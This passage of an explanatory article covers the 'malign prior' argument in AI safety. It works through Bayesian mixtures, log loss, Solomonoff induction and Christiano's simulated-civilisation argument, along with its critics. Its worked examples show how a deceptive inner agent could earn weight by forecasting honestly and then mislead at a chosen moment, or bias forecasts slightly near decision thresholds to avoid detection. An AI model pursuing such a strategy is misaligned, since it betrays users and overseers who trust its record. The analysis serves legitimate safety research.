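# Inner misalignment through malign priors: how an agent inside a predictor gains influence by predicting well

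## Predictors, hypotheses and agents inside them

Inner misalignment through a malign prior is a hypothetical failure of systems that learn to predict. Such a system combines the forecasts of many candidate models and gives more influence to those that have forecast well. If one model contains an agent with its own goals, the agent can gain influence by predicting accurately, then later use that influence by issuing a forecast that serves its goals instead of its best estimate. A prior is the influence each model has before any data arrive, and AI safety researchers call a prior malign when models containing such agents hold a substantial part of it. They first developed the idea for an idealised predictor that no computer can run. How far it applies to practical systems is still disputed.

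### How a mixture learns

Take a forecaster who combines two models of the weather, A and B. Each model is a hypothesis, its share in the combined forecast is its weight, and the combined forecast is a mixture. Both hypotheses start with a weight of 0.5. A puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 80 per cent and B puts it at 40, so the mixture, a weighted average, comes out at 60. Then it rains, and the forecaster adjusts the weights by Bayes' rule:

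new weight = old weight × probability the hypothesis gave to what happened ÷ probability the mixture gave to it

In symbols, w′(h) = w(h) · h(x) / ξ(x), where x is what happened and ξ(x) is the mixture's probability for x, the sum of w(h) · h(x) over all hypotheses. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) derive this rule from the axioms of probability in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. Here A's weight rises to 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67, and B's falls to 0.33. Suppose each model repeats its forecast the next day and it stays dry. A gave dryness a probability of 20 per cent and B gave it 60, so the mixture's probability was one third. A's weight therefore drops to 0.4 and B's rises to 0.6.

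A hypothesis gains weight if and only if it gave the outcome a higher probability than the mixture did. If every hypothesis makes the same forecast, the weights don't change, even if that forecast is excellent.

The score that fits this rule is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A forecast of 50 per cent loses one bit either way, and if something happens that was given probability zero, the loss is infinite. On the rainy day A lost 0.32 bits and B lost 1.32, and this one-bit gap took A's weight from equal to B's to double it. In general, each extra bit of loss halves a hypothesis's weight relative to its rival. *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm* (2022) writes the Bayesian predictor in this form, multiplying each weight by e to the power of minus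 the hypothesis's log loss (in natural logarithms). A hypothesis's starting weight and total loss therefore determine its standing against its rivals. The total does not record which questions it answered well or how much depended on the answers.

Log loss does reward honesty, in a precise sense. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists it among the strictly proper scores, meaning that a forecaster minimises the expected loss only by reporting the probability she actually believes. If she believes an event has probability q and reports p, her expected loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = q. The excess over that minimum is the price of misreporting:

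q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Under the log score, a small misreport adds much less expected loss than a large one. Someone who believes 50 per cent loses an extra 0.03 bits on average by reporting 60 per cent, and 0.74 bits by reporting 90. Other scores penalise misreporting differently. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the example of zero–one loss, which depends only on which side of 50 per cent the forecast fell. A forecaster could move from 60 to 90 per cent without changing that score.

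The number of bits a hypothesis loses by misreporting also has no fixed relation to the damage the misreport can do. Rathmanner and Hutter use a medical case to show that errors differ in importance. A test gives a patient a 10 per cent chance of cancer, and the loss is 1 for a missed cancer and 0.01 for needless treatment. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 with treatment and 0.1 without, so the doctor should treat. Suppose a hypothesis with nearly all the weight computes the 10 per cent chance but reports 0.9 per cent. The doctor then sends the patient home, which has about eleven times the expected loss of treating. The misreport loses the hypothesis only 0.22 bits on average relative to a rival that reported 10 per cent. If the patient is healthy, which happens nine times in ten, the misreporting hypothesis gains a little weight relative to its rival. If the patient has cancer, its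 relative weight falls to about an eleventh of what it was.

However, the mixture gives any sequence of events at least w(h) times the probability that hypothesis h gave it, where w(h) is h's starting weight, because h's contribution is one term in a sum with no negative terms. The mixture's total log loss can therefore never exceed h's by more than log(1/w(h)). If h starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the limit is ten bits, no matter how many predictions the mixture makes. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the hypotheses as experts and the weights as trust, and points out that this bound holds even if none of the experts is correct. If one of them is correct, Rathmanner and Hutter show that the mixture's forecasts also converge on the true probabilities, and that the expected distance between the two, summed over all rounds, stays below a constant that depends on the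 true hypothesis's starting weight.

These results are probably the best reason to expect that a mixture needs no outside correction. But they limit only the total error, so they allow a few bad forecasts at carefully chosen moments as easily as many harmless ones scattered at random.

### Every program as a hypothesis

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed using every possible computer program as a hypothesis. The universal prior gives a program of ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight and twenty extra bits cut it to about a millionth. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the resulting probability of a string x of zeros and ones as M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x. Rathmanner and Hutter describe M(x) as the chance that a general-purpose computer prints x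 when fed coin flips in place of a program. Solomonoff induction is prediction with this prior. After the data x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) sets out an equivalent version in which the programs output probabilities. Solomonoff induction is then an ordinary Bayesian mixture like the one for the weather, but with infinitely many members.

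No program can compute M(x) exactly, because a program that has printed nothing so far might do so after another billion years, and no general method can tell which programs will. Computable procedures can only approach M(x) from below. Researchers value the Solomonoff prior as an ideal because the guarantee above now covers every computable way of predicting. The cap grows with the length of the shortest program for the true process, so simple worlds are quicker to learn than complicated ones. That length depends on the programming language, and changing the language can shift the weights by a large constant factor. The prior also does not penalize running time, as Mark Xu stresses in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), so a program of a few hundred bits can carry out a computation larger than anything the physical universe could hold without losing any weight.

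### Programs that plan

Some programs plan. A program can contain a model of the world, a list of possible outputs and a procedure that picks the output whose consequences rank highest by some standard. It can also contain planning indirectly, by simulating a world in which planning creatures evolve. Either way, it outputs a string of predictions, and the Bayesian update works the same way for it as for any other program. Demski and Garrabrant argue more generally that anyone who searches a space rich enough to contain agents has to account for the possibility that the search may find some.

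The standard vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search; its designer did the optimising. When a learning process selects a model that is itself an optimiser, the learning process is called the base optimiser and the model is called the mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below". Each has an objective, and the objectives can differ.

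Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that learns to reach the doors in a maze. During training all the doors are red, so an agent that seeks doors earns the same reward as one that seeks red things. Training does not favor either agent until a maze has blue doors and red objects that are not doors. Hubinger and colleagues therefore split the problem of getting a system to do what its makers intend into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is the match between the training objective and what the programmers want. Inner alignment is the match between the objective inside the learned model and the training objective.

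A predictor is trained to minimise log loss. The outer alignment question is whether accurate forecasts are what the user needs. The inner alignment question is whether an optimiser inside a high-scoring hypothesis aims at accuracy for its own sake or because accuracy currently serves some other goal. Hubinger and colleagues consider a version of the second case in neural networks, which they call deceptive alignment.

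Here, "inner agent" means any goal-pursuing process inside a hypothesis or a trained model. The term is slightly broader than "mesa-optimiser", which Hubinger and colleagues apply, in deep learning, only to the network as a whole and explicitly not to a smaller agent inside it. A hypothesis is malign if its inner agent would use the hypothesis's weight for ends the user does not share.

### What it means for a hypothesis to "want" weight

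People who discuss these systems often write that a hypothesis "wants" more weight. Some readers have objected that a hypothesis in probability theory is a static object that cannot desire or do anything. Demski, who uses the word in his own examples, has replied that an implemented hypothesis may be a piece of code that does all sorts of things, and that "wants" describes a tendency. Hypotheses that behave in ways that gain them weight become influential, so the influential hypotheses are likely to show that behaviour, whether or not any of them has desires. Biologists use the same shorthand when they write that a gene "wants" to spread.

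The shorthand doesn't cover everything the malign-prior story needs. Selection by past accuracy explains how a hypothesis gains weight, but it doesn't obviously explain why a hypothesis would give up weight by misreporting, since misreports lose bits on average and selection works against them (at least where the forecast has no effect on the event). Explaining that requires an inner agent in the full sense, one that represents the future, treats weight as a means, and gives some up for something it ranks higher. Such an agent can be accurate for a million rounds because of what it plans to do in the next one, and until then its record looks just like that of a hypothesis with no plans.

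### How the argument developed

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, published the original argument in a 2016 blog post, which suggested that simulated civilisations might control much of the universal prior's weight. In June 2019 Hubinger and colleagues supplied the general vocabulary, with trained neural networks in mind. That October Demski wrote a parable about the Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary forecasting machine whose forecasts change what people do. John_Maxwell (2019) soon questioned, in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, whether such a machine would make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. Xu's 2020 exposition laid out Christiano's reasoning step by step, with counterarguments and replies. Later, in a long exchange under Michael Cohen's rebuttal, *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano conceded that his 2016 post had been "pretty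 unclear" and retold the argument as a story. The exchange did not settle the matter, and in a later post, *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, a former sceptic grants the argument some credence but keeps many reservations.

Much of the disagreement is about what an inner agent could achieve in a particular setting. Settings differ, for example, in whether the predictor learns the answers to all the questions it is asked or only a few, and in whether its forecasts help cause the events they predict. A deviation is a prediction that deliberately differs from the inner agent's best estimate. To judge a setting, it helps to ask how the inner agent gains influence, what it loses through a deviation, and what in the environment makes that loss larger or smaller.

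## One dishonest hypothesis among three: how weight is gained and lost

A mixture of three hypotheses is enough to show how an inner agent gains influence by forecasting well and loses it by deviating. Each round has two possible outcomes, one of which has a true probability of 0.8. The crude hypothesis C always gives both outcomes 0.5, and it starts with a weight of 0.90 because it is so simple. H and M start with 0.05 each. The honest hypothesis H always reports the true probability. The malign hypothesis M contains an inner agent that also knows the true probability, but reports it only until a round in which a different forecast would serve the agent better.

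### Ten accurate forecasts

In the first round, the mixture gives the likelier outcome a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53. If that outcome happens, Bayes' rule multiplies C's weight by 0.5/0.53 and the other two weights by 0.8/0.53, so C falls to 0.85 while H and M rise to 0.075 each. M deviates in round 11 and then goes back to honest forecasts. If the likelier outcome keeps coming up, the weights change as follows.

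| Point in the example | C | H | M | Mixture's next forecast if M is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.53 |
| After 5 rounds | 0.462 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.66 |
| After 10 rounds | 0.076 | 0.462 | 0.462 | 0.78 |
| After M's deviation in round 11 | 0.092 | 0.897 | 0.011 | 0.77 |
| After 9 more honest rounds | 0.001 | 0.986 | 0.012 | 0.80 |

Ten likely outcomes in a row have about an 11 per cent chance of happening. At the normal rate of four likely outcomes in five, M and H would need about 24 rounds to gain as much on C.

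M's weight has grown ninefold by round ten, and all of the gain came from C. Against H it has gained nothing. When the learner updates two weights, the mixture's own forecast cancels out of their ratio:

new ratio M/H = old ratio M/H × m(x)/h(x)

Here m(x) and h(x) are the probabilities that M and H gave to what happened. As long as these are equal, the last fraction is 1 and the ratio stays at its prior value. This limits how much weight M can gain by predicting accurately. With equal starting weights, M's weight can approach 50 per cent but never pass it. If H had started with 0.09 and M with 0.01, the limit would be 10 per cent.

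More data does not help the user here either. Long training gets rid of C, but if M has no reason to deviate in any round, ten million rounds distinguish M from H no better than ten do.

### The deviation

In round 11, M gives the more likely outcome a probability of 0.01. The mixture's forecast for that outcome is then 0.462 × 0.8 + 0.462 × 0.01 + 0.076 × 0.5, or 0.41. It would have been 0.78 if M had stayed honest. A user who prepares for whichever outcome the forecast favors will therefore prepare for the less likely one.

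The drop is M's weight times the distance M moved its own forecast, 0.46 × 0.79. In the first round, the same shift would have lowered the mixture's forecast by only four percentage points, compared with 37 now. By waiting, M increased its influence on the mixture ninefold and lost no weight relative to H.

Then the more likely outcome happens. M had assigned it an eightieth of the probability that H did, so M's weight falls to an eightieth of H's. M ends up with about 1 per cent of the total weight and H with 90 per cent.

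That is the usual result, but one time in five the unlikely outcome happens. M gave it a probability of 0.99, so M would then have 78 per cent of the weight and H would have 16 per cent. Assigning that probability still hurts M on average, because its expected log loss is 4.6 bits higher than H's.

### When the loss is permanent

Whether M can regain its weight depends on which other hypotheses are in the mixture. If H is removed, M competes with C alone. The deviation divided M's weight relative to C's by 50 (0.5 divided by 0.01), and each later round in which the likelier outcome happens multiplies it by 1.6. M therefore recovers after nine such rounds, which give a factor of 69, or after about 20 rounds at the normal rate. It can then deviate again, and can repeat this for as long as the mixture runs. Each deviation would also do more damage than it did with H present, because M would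 hold 86 per cent of the weight after the first ten rounds and could pull the forecast from 0.76 down to 0.08.

With H present, M's nine good rounds are good for H too. M regains weight relative to C, but its weight stays at one-eightieth of H's, so its share of the total levels off at 1/81, or 1.2 per cent.

Could M catch up with H by luck? Suppose events really do occur with the probabilities that H reports. Each round multiplies the ratio M/H by m(x)/h(x), and x happens with probability h(x). The average multiplier is therefore

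Σ h(x) · m(x)/h(x) = Σ m(x) = 1

because M's probabilities add up to one, whatever they are. The expected ratio after the next round always equals the ratio now. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale, and *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) gives essentially this proof for the odds between any model and the true one. M's deviation is no exception. It multiplied the ratio by 1/80 with a probability of 0.8, and would have multiplied it by 4.95 with a probability of 0.2, which averages to 0.01 + 0.99 = 1.

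Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, limits how far such a quantity can climb. If a martingale is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches c times its present value is at most 1/c, even over an unlimited number of rounds. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) recounts that Ville called this the theorem of gamblers' ruin, because it means that a gambler who starts with one coin and tries to empty the casino will probably fail. The ratio of M to H must grow 80-fold for M to draw level, so the probability that M ever does is at most 1/80.

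Honest forecasts would leave the ratio fixed, so M would have to take risks to reach its target. It could give the likelier outcome a probability of 1 in every round. Each success would then multiply its weight relative to H's by 1.25, and the first failure would permanently reduce its weight to zero. M would need twenty successes in a row, which happens 1.15 per cent of the time. This is slightly below the bound of 1/80, or 1.25 per cent, because twenty successes multiply M's relative weight by 87, which overshoots the target. The bound is exact only for a martingale that never overshoots. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) uses this fact to sharpen statistical tests.

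Statisticians use the same inequality when they want to check their data continually and stop at any moment. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) treats model comparison in neuroscience as a series of bets. A researcher can reject a model at the usual 5 per cent level as soon as a rival model's wealth has grown by a factor of 20. By that standard, M's one deviation gave H four times the lead needed to reject M.

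All of this assumes that H is right. H has matched M so far, but it may not continue to. Suppose the world changes and the more likely outcome now has a probability of 0.9. If M changes its forecast to 0.9 while H stays at 0.8, M gains 0.037 nats per round on average (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits) and makes up the factor of 80 in about 120 rounds. M can regain weight it lost elsewhere on any subject where it can predict better than every honest hypothesis. The argument also assumes that the learner sees the outcomes and that the forecast doesn't affect them, so it doesn't cover questions whose answers are never checked or forecasts that help cause the event.

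### The error budget

The limit of log(1/w) on the mixture's excess loss over H, where w is H's starting weight, has a second proof that also shows where the errors go. Applying Bayes' rule round after round gives

H's weight now = H's starting weight × (probability H gave to all the events so far) ÷ (probability the mixture gave to them)

The logarithm of that last quotient is the mixture's total log loss minus H's. So the mixture's excess loss over H up to any point is the logarithm of the factor by which H's weight has grown. Since no weight can exceed 1, the excess can't exceed log(1/w). If H is the true hypothesis, we can read this as a limit on the mixture's total avoidable error, however long it runs.

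In the example, H starts with a weight of 0.05, so the budget is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. The first ten rounds use 3.21 bits while C loses weight. M's deviation uses another 0.96, leaving 0.16. M's misleading forecast therefore used less than a third as much of the budget as C's harmless vagueness.

The derivation does not refer to dates. If M had waited until C's weight was negligible, H would have held half the total weight and one bit of the budget would have remained. M could have used that bit in round 50 or round 5,000,000.

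With more malign hypotheses, deviations can account for all the extra loss the limit allows. Replace C and M with twenty malign hypotheses whose starting weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 2^−20, and let H have the remaining 2^−20. All of them forecast honestly until the first, which holds half the weight, gives probability zero to what then happens. The mixture gives that outcome half the probability H does, so it loses one bit more than H. The first hypothesis drops out and the others' weights double, so the second now holds half the weight and can deviate in the same way. After twenty such forecasts, H has all the weight and the mixture has lost exactly 20 bits more than H, which is the limit. Between deviations, the remaining hypotheses agree and their weights don't change, so the gaps can be of any length.

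People have disagreed about how reassuring the limit is. In the discussion under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, one participant expected good behaviour partly because the limit also holds for a version of Solomonoff induction that considers only programs below a certain length and running time. Another replied that an inner optimiser also has a very low total error, well below the limit, and can choose when to make its deliberate mistakes. The example supports the reply. The limit is still useful because it rules out a mixture that keeps misleading its user for ever on questions whose answers it learns, but a user who could be ruined by a single forecast needs a different kind of guarantee.

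### Small deviations are cheap

M could also spread its dishonesty over many forecasts. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.5, H reports 0.5 and M reports 0.5 + δ. M's expected extra loss in nats is

−½ ln(1 + 2δ) − ½ ln(1 − 2δ) = −½ ln(1 − 4δ²) ≈ 2δ²

The loss grows with the square of the shift, so M loses only 0.0002 nats on a shift of one percentage point and about 2 nats over 10,000 of them. This typically leaves M with 14 per cent of H's weight. Chance has a large effect at this scale, and M would finish the 10,000 rounds ahead of H about one time in six.

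| Size of each shift from 0.5 | Expected cost of one shift (nats) | Shifts that 2 nats pay for | Total movement (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.5 points | 2 | 1 | 49.5 |
| 10 points | 0.0204 | 98 | 980 |
| 1 point | 0.0002 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 points | 0.000002 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

Making each shift a tenth as large allows ten times as much total movement for the same expected loss of weight. The formula is for even odds, where a shift of a given size loses the least weight. Moving a forecast from 1 per cent to 2 loses about sixteen times as much as moving one from 50 to 51.

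These are shifts in M's own forecast, and the mixture moves only in proportion to M's weight. To move the mixture by one point from even odds, M must shift its forecast by 20 points if its weight is 0.05, and by about 2 points if its weight is 0.46. The expected scoring penalty for the smaller shift is roughly ninety times lower. After ten accurate rounds, M can therefore make small deviations at little penalty, and it also has the option of one large deviation.

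M could usually do very little with one-point biases, since few decisions depend on a single percentage point unless they are close to a threshold. If a farmer irrigates whenever the chance of rain is below 50 per cent, M can leave most forecasts alone and shift only those at 49 or 51, where a point or two changes what the farmer does. It would then sacrifice weight only in those rounds. Such a bias is also hard to detect from the record. Over 10,000 events at even odds, the observed frequency typically differs from the true one by half a point, so a one-point bias in every forecast would be only just detectable. Someone who compared M's forecasts with H's would see the difference immediately, but would still need the outcomes to know which of the two was wrong.

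### Weights as money

The same arithmetic describes a betting market. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) study traders who buy and sell shares that pay one dollar if an event happens. The traders follow the Kelly rule, so each stakes the fraction of her wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth after the bet. If she believes the event has probability p and a share costs q, with q no higher than p, that fraction is (p − q)/(1 − q). The price at which purchases and sales balance is then the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. If the event happens, each trader's wealth is multiplied by p/q, which is Bayes' rule with wealth in place of weight.

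The three hypotheses can be treated as traders with $100 between them. C has $90, H and M have $5 each, and the first price is 53 cents. M stakes 57 per cent of its money, $2.87, and ends the round with $7.55. H does the same. C loses the $5.09 that they gain together, and H and M take nothing from each other because they agree. The error budget reflects the fact that a trader can't end up with more than all the money in the market, and Beygelzimer and colleagues prove the limit this way.

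By round 11 M has $46. Reporting 0.01 amounts to betting $45 of it against an outcome that M considers likely. The bet pushes the price down to 41 cents and then loses, and H collects over $43. A deviation is an attempt to manipulate the market, and it enriches whoever trades against it. Beygelzimer and colleagues assume that traders ignore their own effect on the price, whereas M cares about little else. M's gains and losses are the same either way, because the formula for wealth depends only on the probability that a trader bets on.

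In their simulation of 100 such traders, each with a fixed random belief, the price followed the observed frequency of the event very closely because money moved to the traders who had been right. They also examine a more cautious trader, who stakes only a fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends. She behaves like a full Kelly bettor whose belief lies between her own and the market price. If the fraction is zero, she accepts the market price, makes no bet and keeps her money.

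### Traders who may abstain

A hypothesis in an ordinary mixture must forecast everything, including subjects it has no information about. Suppose H predicts rain as well as M does but has no information about wind, where it reports 0.5 and M correctly reports 0.8. After ten rounds about wind in which the likelier outcome happens, M outweighs H by a factor of 110. M can then deviate on a question about rain, lose a factor of 80 to H, and still outweigh it. H's accuracy about rain did not protect the user, because H had already lost too much weight on the questions about wind.

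If H can abstain, it doesn't bet in the windy rounds and keeps its $5. M then wins money only from C and finishes with about $82, 16 times as much as H. In this case, the same deviation leaves M with a fifth of H's wealth.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) builds a learning method around traders of this kind. It deals with uncertainty about logical and mathematical questions whose answers follow from the axioms but haven't been worked out yet, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The learner quotes a price between zero and one dollar for every sentence in a formal language, and treats the price as its probability that the sentence is true. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another. Each day a trader may choose which sentences to trade and how many shares of each to buy or sell. A trader who understands only the digits of π can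 trade in sentences about them and ignore the rest of mathematics.

The learner has to set prices that no trader can exploit. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed sum while its possible gains grow without limit. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day and, once the sentence had been proved, make a certain profit of 50 cents on each new share. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable learner can avoid exploitation by every trader whose strategy a computer can work out in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number. Their algorithm combines the strategies of more and more traders and searches for prices at which the combination cannot gain.

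This is a limited improvement in the malign case. The user no longer needs a single honest hypothesis that is as good as M at everything, only some trader with money left that predicts better than M on the question where M deviates. But M can also abstain from subjects where it would lose, and save its wealth for when it deviates.

The guarantee also leaves the same gap as the error budget. If M kept certain prices wrong indefinitely, in a pattern an efficient trader could recognise, that trader could make unlimited profit, which the method rules out. A finite number of wrong prices yields only a finite profit, which the method permits. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold in the limit or after a delay for which they have only poor bounds, so the price of a sentence may still be badly wrong on any particular day.

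## A simulated civilisation inside Solomonoff induction

In the three-hypothesis example, H and M had equal starting weights by assumption, and M could never gain on H by forecasting well. Solomonoff induction gives shorter programs more starting weight. If the shortest malign program that fits the data is shorter than the shortest honest one, it starts with more weight and keeps its lead for as long as both predict correctly. Christiano argued in 2016 that this would probably happen if anybody used the universal prior for an important decision, because the shortest programs that fit the data would contain civilisations with plans of their own.

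### A universe as a shortcut

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* introduces the argument with an invented programming language, python^10, in which a programmer must type every letter ten times except inside quotation marks. Python's exec command runs quoted text as a program, so for almost any long task, the shortest python^10 program is a normal Python program in quotation marks with exec in front of it. Any safeguard that python^10 had and Python lacked would not apply to that quoted program.

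Simulating a whole universe could be a shortcut of the same kind. To predict what a certain person will type next, a program could simulate the person and the room, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning, and the largest simulation may well have the shortest program. A program that starts with the Earth has to describe the arrangement of its roughly 10^51 electrons, while a program that starts with the early universe can compute that arrangement from simple laws and a simple initial state. Xu adds another option, a program that simulates a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours and report what the person types.

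It may take very few bits to specify a program that produces intelligent life. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by one fixed rule, and Xu notes that the rule fits into six bytes in one programming language. Xu allows eight more bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and two for an instruction such as "read this cell every so many steps". The total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though Xu gives a cautious range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The starting pattern is the least certain part of the estimate. Ten live cells are enough for endless growth, and twelve are enough for a pattern that copies itself in a variant called HighLife, but these patterns are far simpler than intelligent life.

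Christiano argued that, given enough time, life in such a universe would spread until it controlled much of what happened there. Its scientists might notice that their physics is very simple and conclude that programs simulating their universe have noticeable weight in somebody's universal prior. Their actions would affect those programs' outputs. Xu gives an example from our own universe: a program that simulates it and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. Anyone who could move the iron would control what the program prints. That program is long, so it has hardly any weight, but a civilisation could look for the places that the shortest programs would read and put its messages there.

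The simulated civilisation's motive is to gain influence over other universes. If someone in another universe relies on the prior for an important decision, whoever controls the forecast can steer that decision. No signal has to pass between the universes, because the predictor in one computes the other. People in this debate call such influence acausal.

To influence a predictor, the civilisation would simulate many universes, find the predictors that guide important decisions, and copy the data each has received. It would broadcast those data, followed by a continuation it chose. The program that simulates the civilisation would then have correctly predicted all the data that such a predictor had received. When the decision came, the predictor's forecast would be whatever the civilisation had chosen.

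Xu argues that such a program contains only the laws of a universe, a starting state and a rule for reading the output. The inhabitants themselves come up with the plan to stop being honest at some point, so the program doesn't need an extra instruction that would make it longer than an honest one. Their planning takes computing time but adds no bits to the program.

### Counting the bits

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so we can compare two explanations of the same data by counting the bits in the shortest description of each.

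Suppose the data come from a camera on Earth. The camera program computes our universe and reads off what the camera records. The civilisation program computes another universe and reads off what its inhabitants broadcast. The bit counts below are invented, although 350 bits is roughly enough to pick out one cubic centimetre of the observable universe and one second of its history.

| Part of the description | Camera program | Civilisation program |
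|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state of the universe | 300 | 300 |
| Where and when to read | 350 | 60 |
| How to turn what is there into zeros and ones | 150 | 40 |
| Which data stream the inhabitants chose to copy | – | 40 |
| The chance that they try this at all | – | 10 |
| Total | 800 | 450 |

The civilisation program is 350 bits shorter, so its weight is 2^350 times larger, or about 10^105 times.

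The camera program is longer because it has to single out an arbitrary object in an arbitrary place from everything else that could have been the source of the data, including the insides of stars and clouds of dust. The civilisation wants to influence decisions, so it considers only data that guide them. If there are a trillion such streams, choosing one takes 40 bits. In his exchange with Cohen, Christiano likewise puts the number of bits at the base-2 logarithm of the number of predictions the manipulators want to influence. The civilisation also decides where to write, so it can use whichever place and code have the shortest descriptions.

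This saving is known as the anthropic update. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* identifies it as the difficulty in Christiano's argument: the civilisation can take into account that someone is feeding the data to a predictor with a particular prior, and Solomonoff induction can't do so on its own. Part of the saving comes from the choice of programming language, because the civilisation need only consider predictors whose language gives the civilisation's universe a short description. Xu guesses that between one predictor in a million and one in a billion qualifies, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring the rest, the civilisation could concentrate its efforts by a factor of 10^9 to 10^12, saving 30 to 40 bits.

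The real totals could be far larger. Xu estimates that the data behind an important decision would contain at least a megabyte of information about the circumstances, but concedes that this reasoning may be backwards. Many of those bits would not affect the comparison, however, because any data that neither program can compress, such as the outcomes of quantum events, lengthens both programs equally.

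How much influence would the civilisation lose by deviating? Many programs contain such civilisations, and they need not all deviate at once. If half of their remaining weight goes on each wrong forecast, the camera program draws level only after 350 of them, which the error budget allows. (John Wentworth's objection that enough data would remove the malign programs depends on the learner seeing the answers.)

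The comparison also leaves out a possible third program, which would make the anthropic update directly with a rule such as "find a data stream that someone is predicting with this prior in order to decide something important, and print it". It would have no inhabitants who might deviate. With the same 40 bits for choosing the stream, it would tie with the civilisation program if the rule took 410 bits, including any physics it needed. Cohen thinks such a rule could be short, since Christiano explained it in a few sentences. Christiano answers that describing a prior in its own programming language takes many more bits than describing a simple universe with life in it. Cohen replies that the civilisation faces the same overhead, but grants that intuitions can reasonably vary. The argument may well depend on how many bits the rule takes, which neither of them estimates.

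### Can the inhabitants reach the output?

Cohen's main objection is that the inhabitants of the simulated universe can't observe what it outputs. He describes each hypothesis as a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, which computes on its work tapes and writes its predictions on a separate output tape that it can never read. The simulated universe is on the work tapes, and nothing on the output tape affects it. For every machine that writes 1 in some situation, an equally short machine writes 0. In one of Cohen's examples, the machine has 80 output instructions, each of which can write 0, write 1 or do nothing. The inhabitants therefore face 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which no experiment can reduce.

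He also doubts that they would want to deviate. If their simulation continues only while its output matches somebody's data, their current behaviour already works and a deliberate error would end their world, so they should carry on as before.

Christiano answered with a story in which our descendants discover, after an extremely long time, that a Turing machine with 22 states could compute their physics. They take this as a clue that they may be living inside someone's universal prior. They don't know how the machine's output works, so they try many ways of influencing it at once. They run high-energy experiments that would put some machines into states that never occur naturally, build giant structures, and install vast numbers of cameras. They never find out whether any of this worked.

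Most output rules print garbage whatever the inhabitants do, and are ruled out because their output doesn't match the data. Among the rest, Christiano compares rules for reading one of these beacons with rules for reading an ordinary camera on old Earth. The camera's data are stored as patterns of magnetisation on a hard drive, on a planet moving through space, so a rule for reading them is also complicated. He is confident that the rules for reading the beacons would be far shorter.

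He also answers the point about swapping 0 and 1. Suppose the data so far are 0110 and the civilisation wants the next forecast to be 1, so it broadcasts 01101. A machine that swaps the symbols prints 10010, which is wrong from the first bit, so the predictor discards it. The civilisation loses some weight because it doesn't know the code, but a swap can't reverse its forecast while leaving the earlier bits correct.

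Cohen was not persuaded, partly because of the role of chance in the story. Christiano had pointed out that a civilisation could decide to make the attempt with a probability of 1 per cent, which would take only 7 bits to specify. Cohen objected that agents with goals don't normally stake everything on a guess because a coin came up heads. If every step of the plan needs a few more bits to override what sensible agents would do, he said, the total grows and the agents' own reasoning no longer explains much of the behaviour. Christiano replied that the civilisation would choose the best strategy available, so it should do at least as well as it would by choosing at random.

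The example with the swapped symbols seems to show that the inhabitants could steer a forecast without seeing their output, but not that they could do so in few bits. If reading their message took 450 bits instead of the 100 in the table, the civilisation program would have no advantage left.

Xu discusses the related worry that the simplest rules would start reading at the beginning of the universe, long before anyone could control the output. But a program that reads a camera also has to start late, and a late start need not take many bits to specify, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. Physics might also prevent the inhabitants from changing a cell as fast as the simplest rule reads it, in which case they would have to use the simplest output they can control.

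### Can they reason about a prior they can't compute?

No program can compute the universal prior, including a program that contains a civilisation. In August 2024 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that this is a problem for inhabitants who search other universes for people who use the prior. A universe where people could really use it would be uncomputable, so the inhabitants couldn't simulate it. In any universe they can simulate, people must be using a computable substitute. So although the inhabitants can influence the real prior, they can't reason about it well enough to know what to broadcast, and they may have no influence over the substitute that they can reason about.

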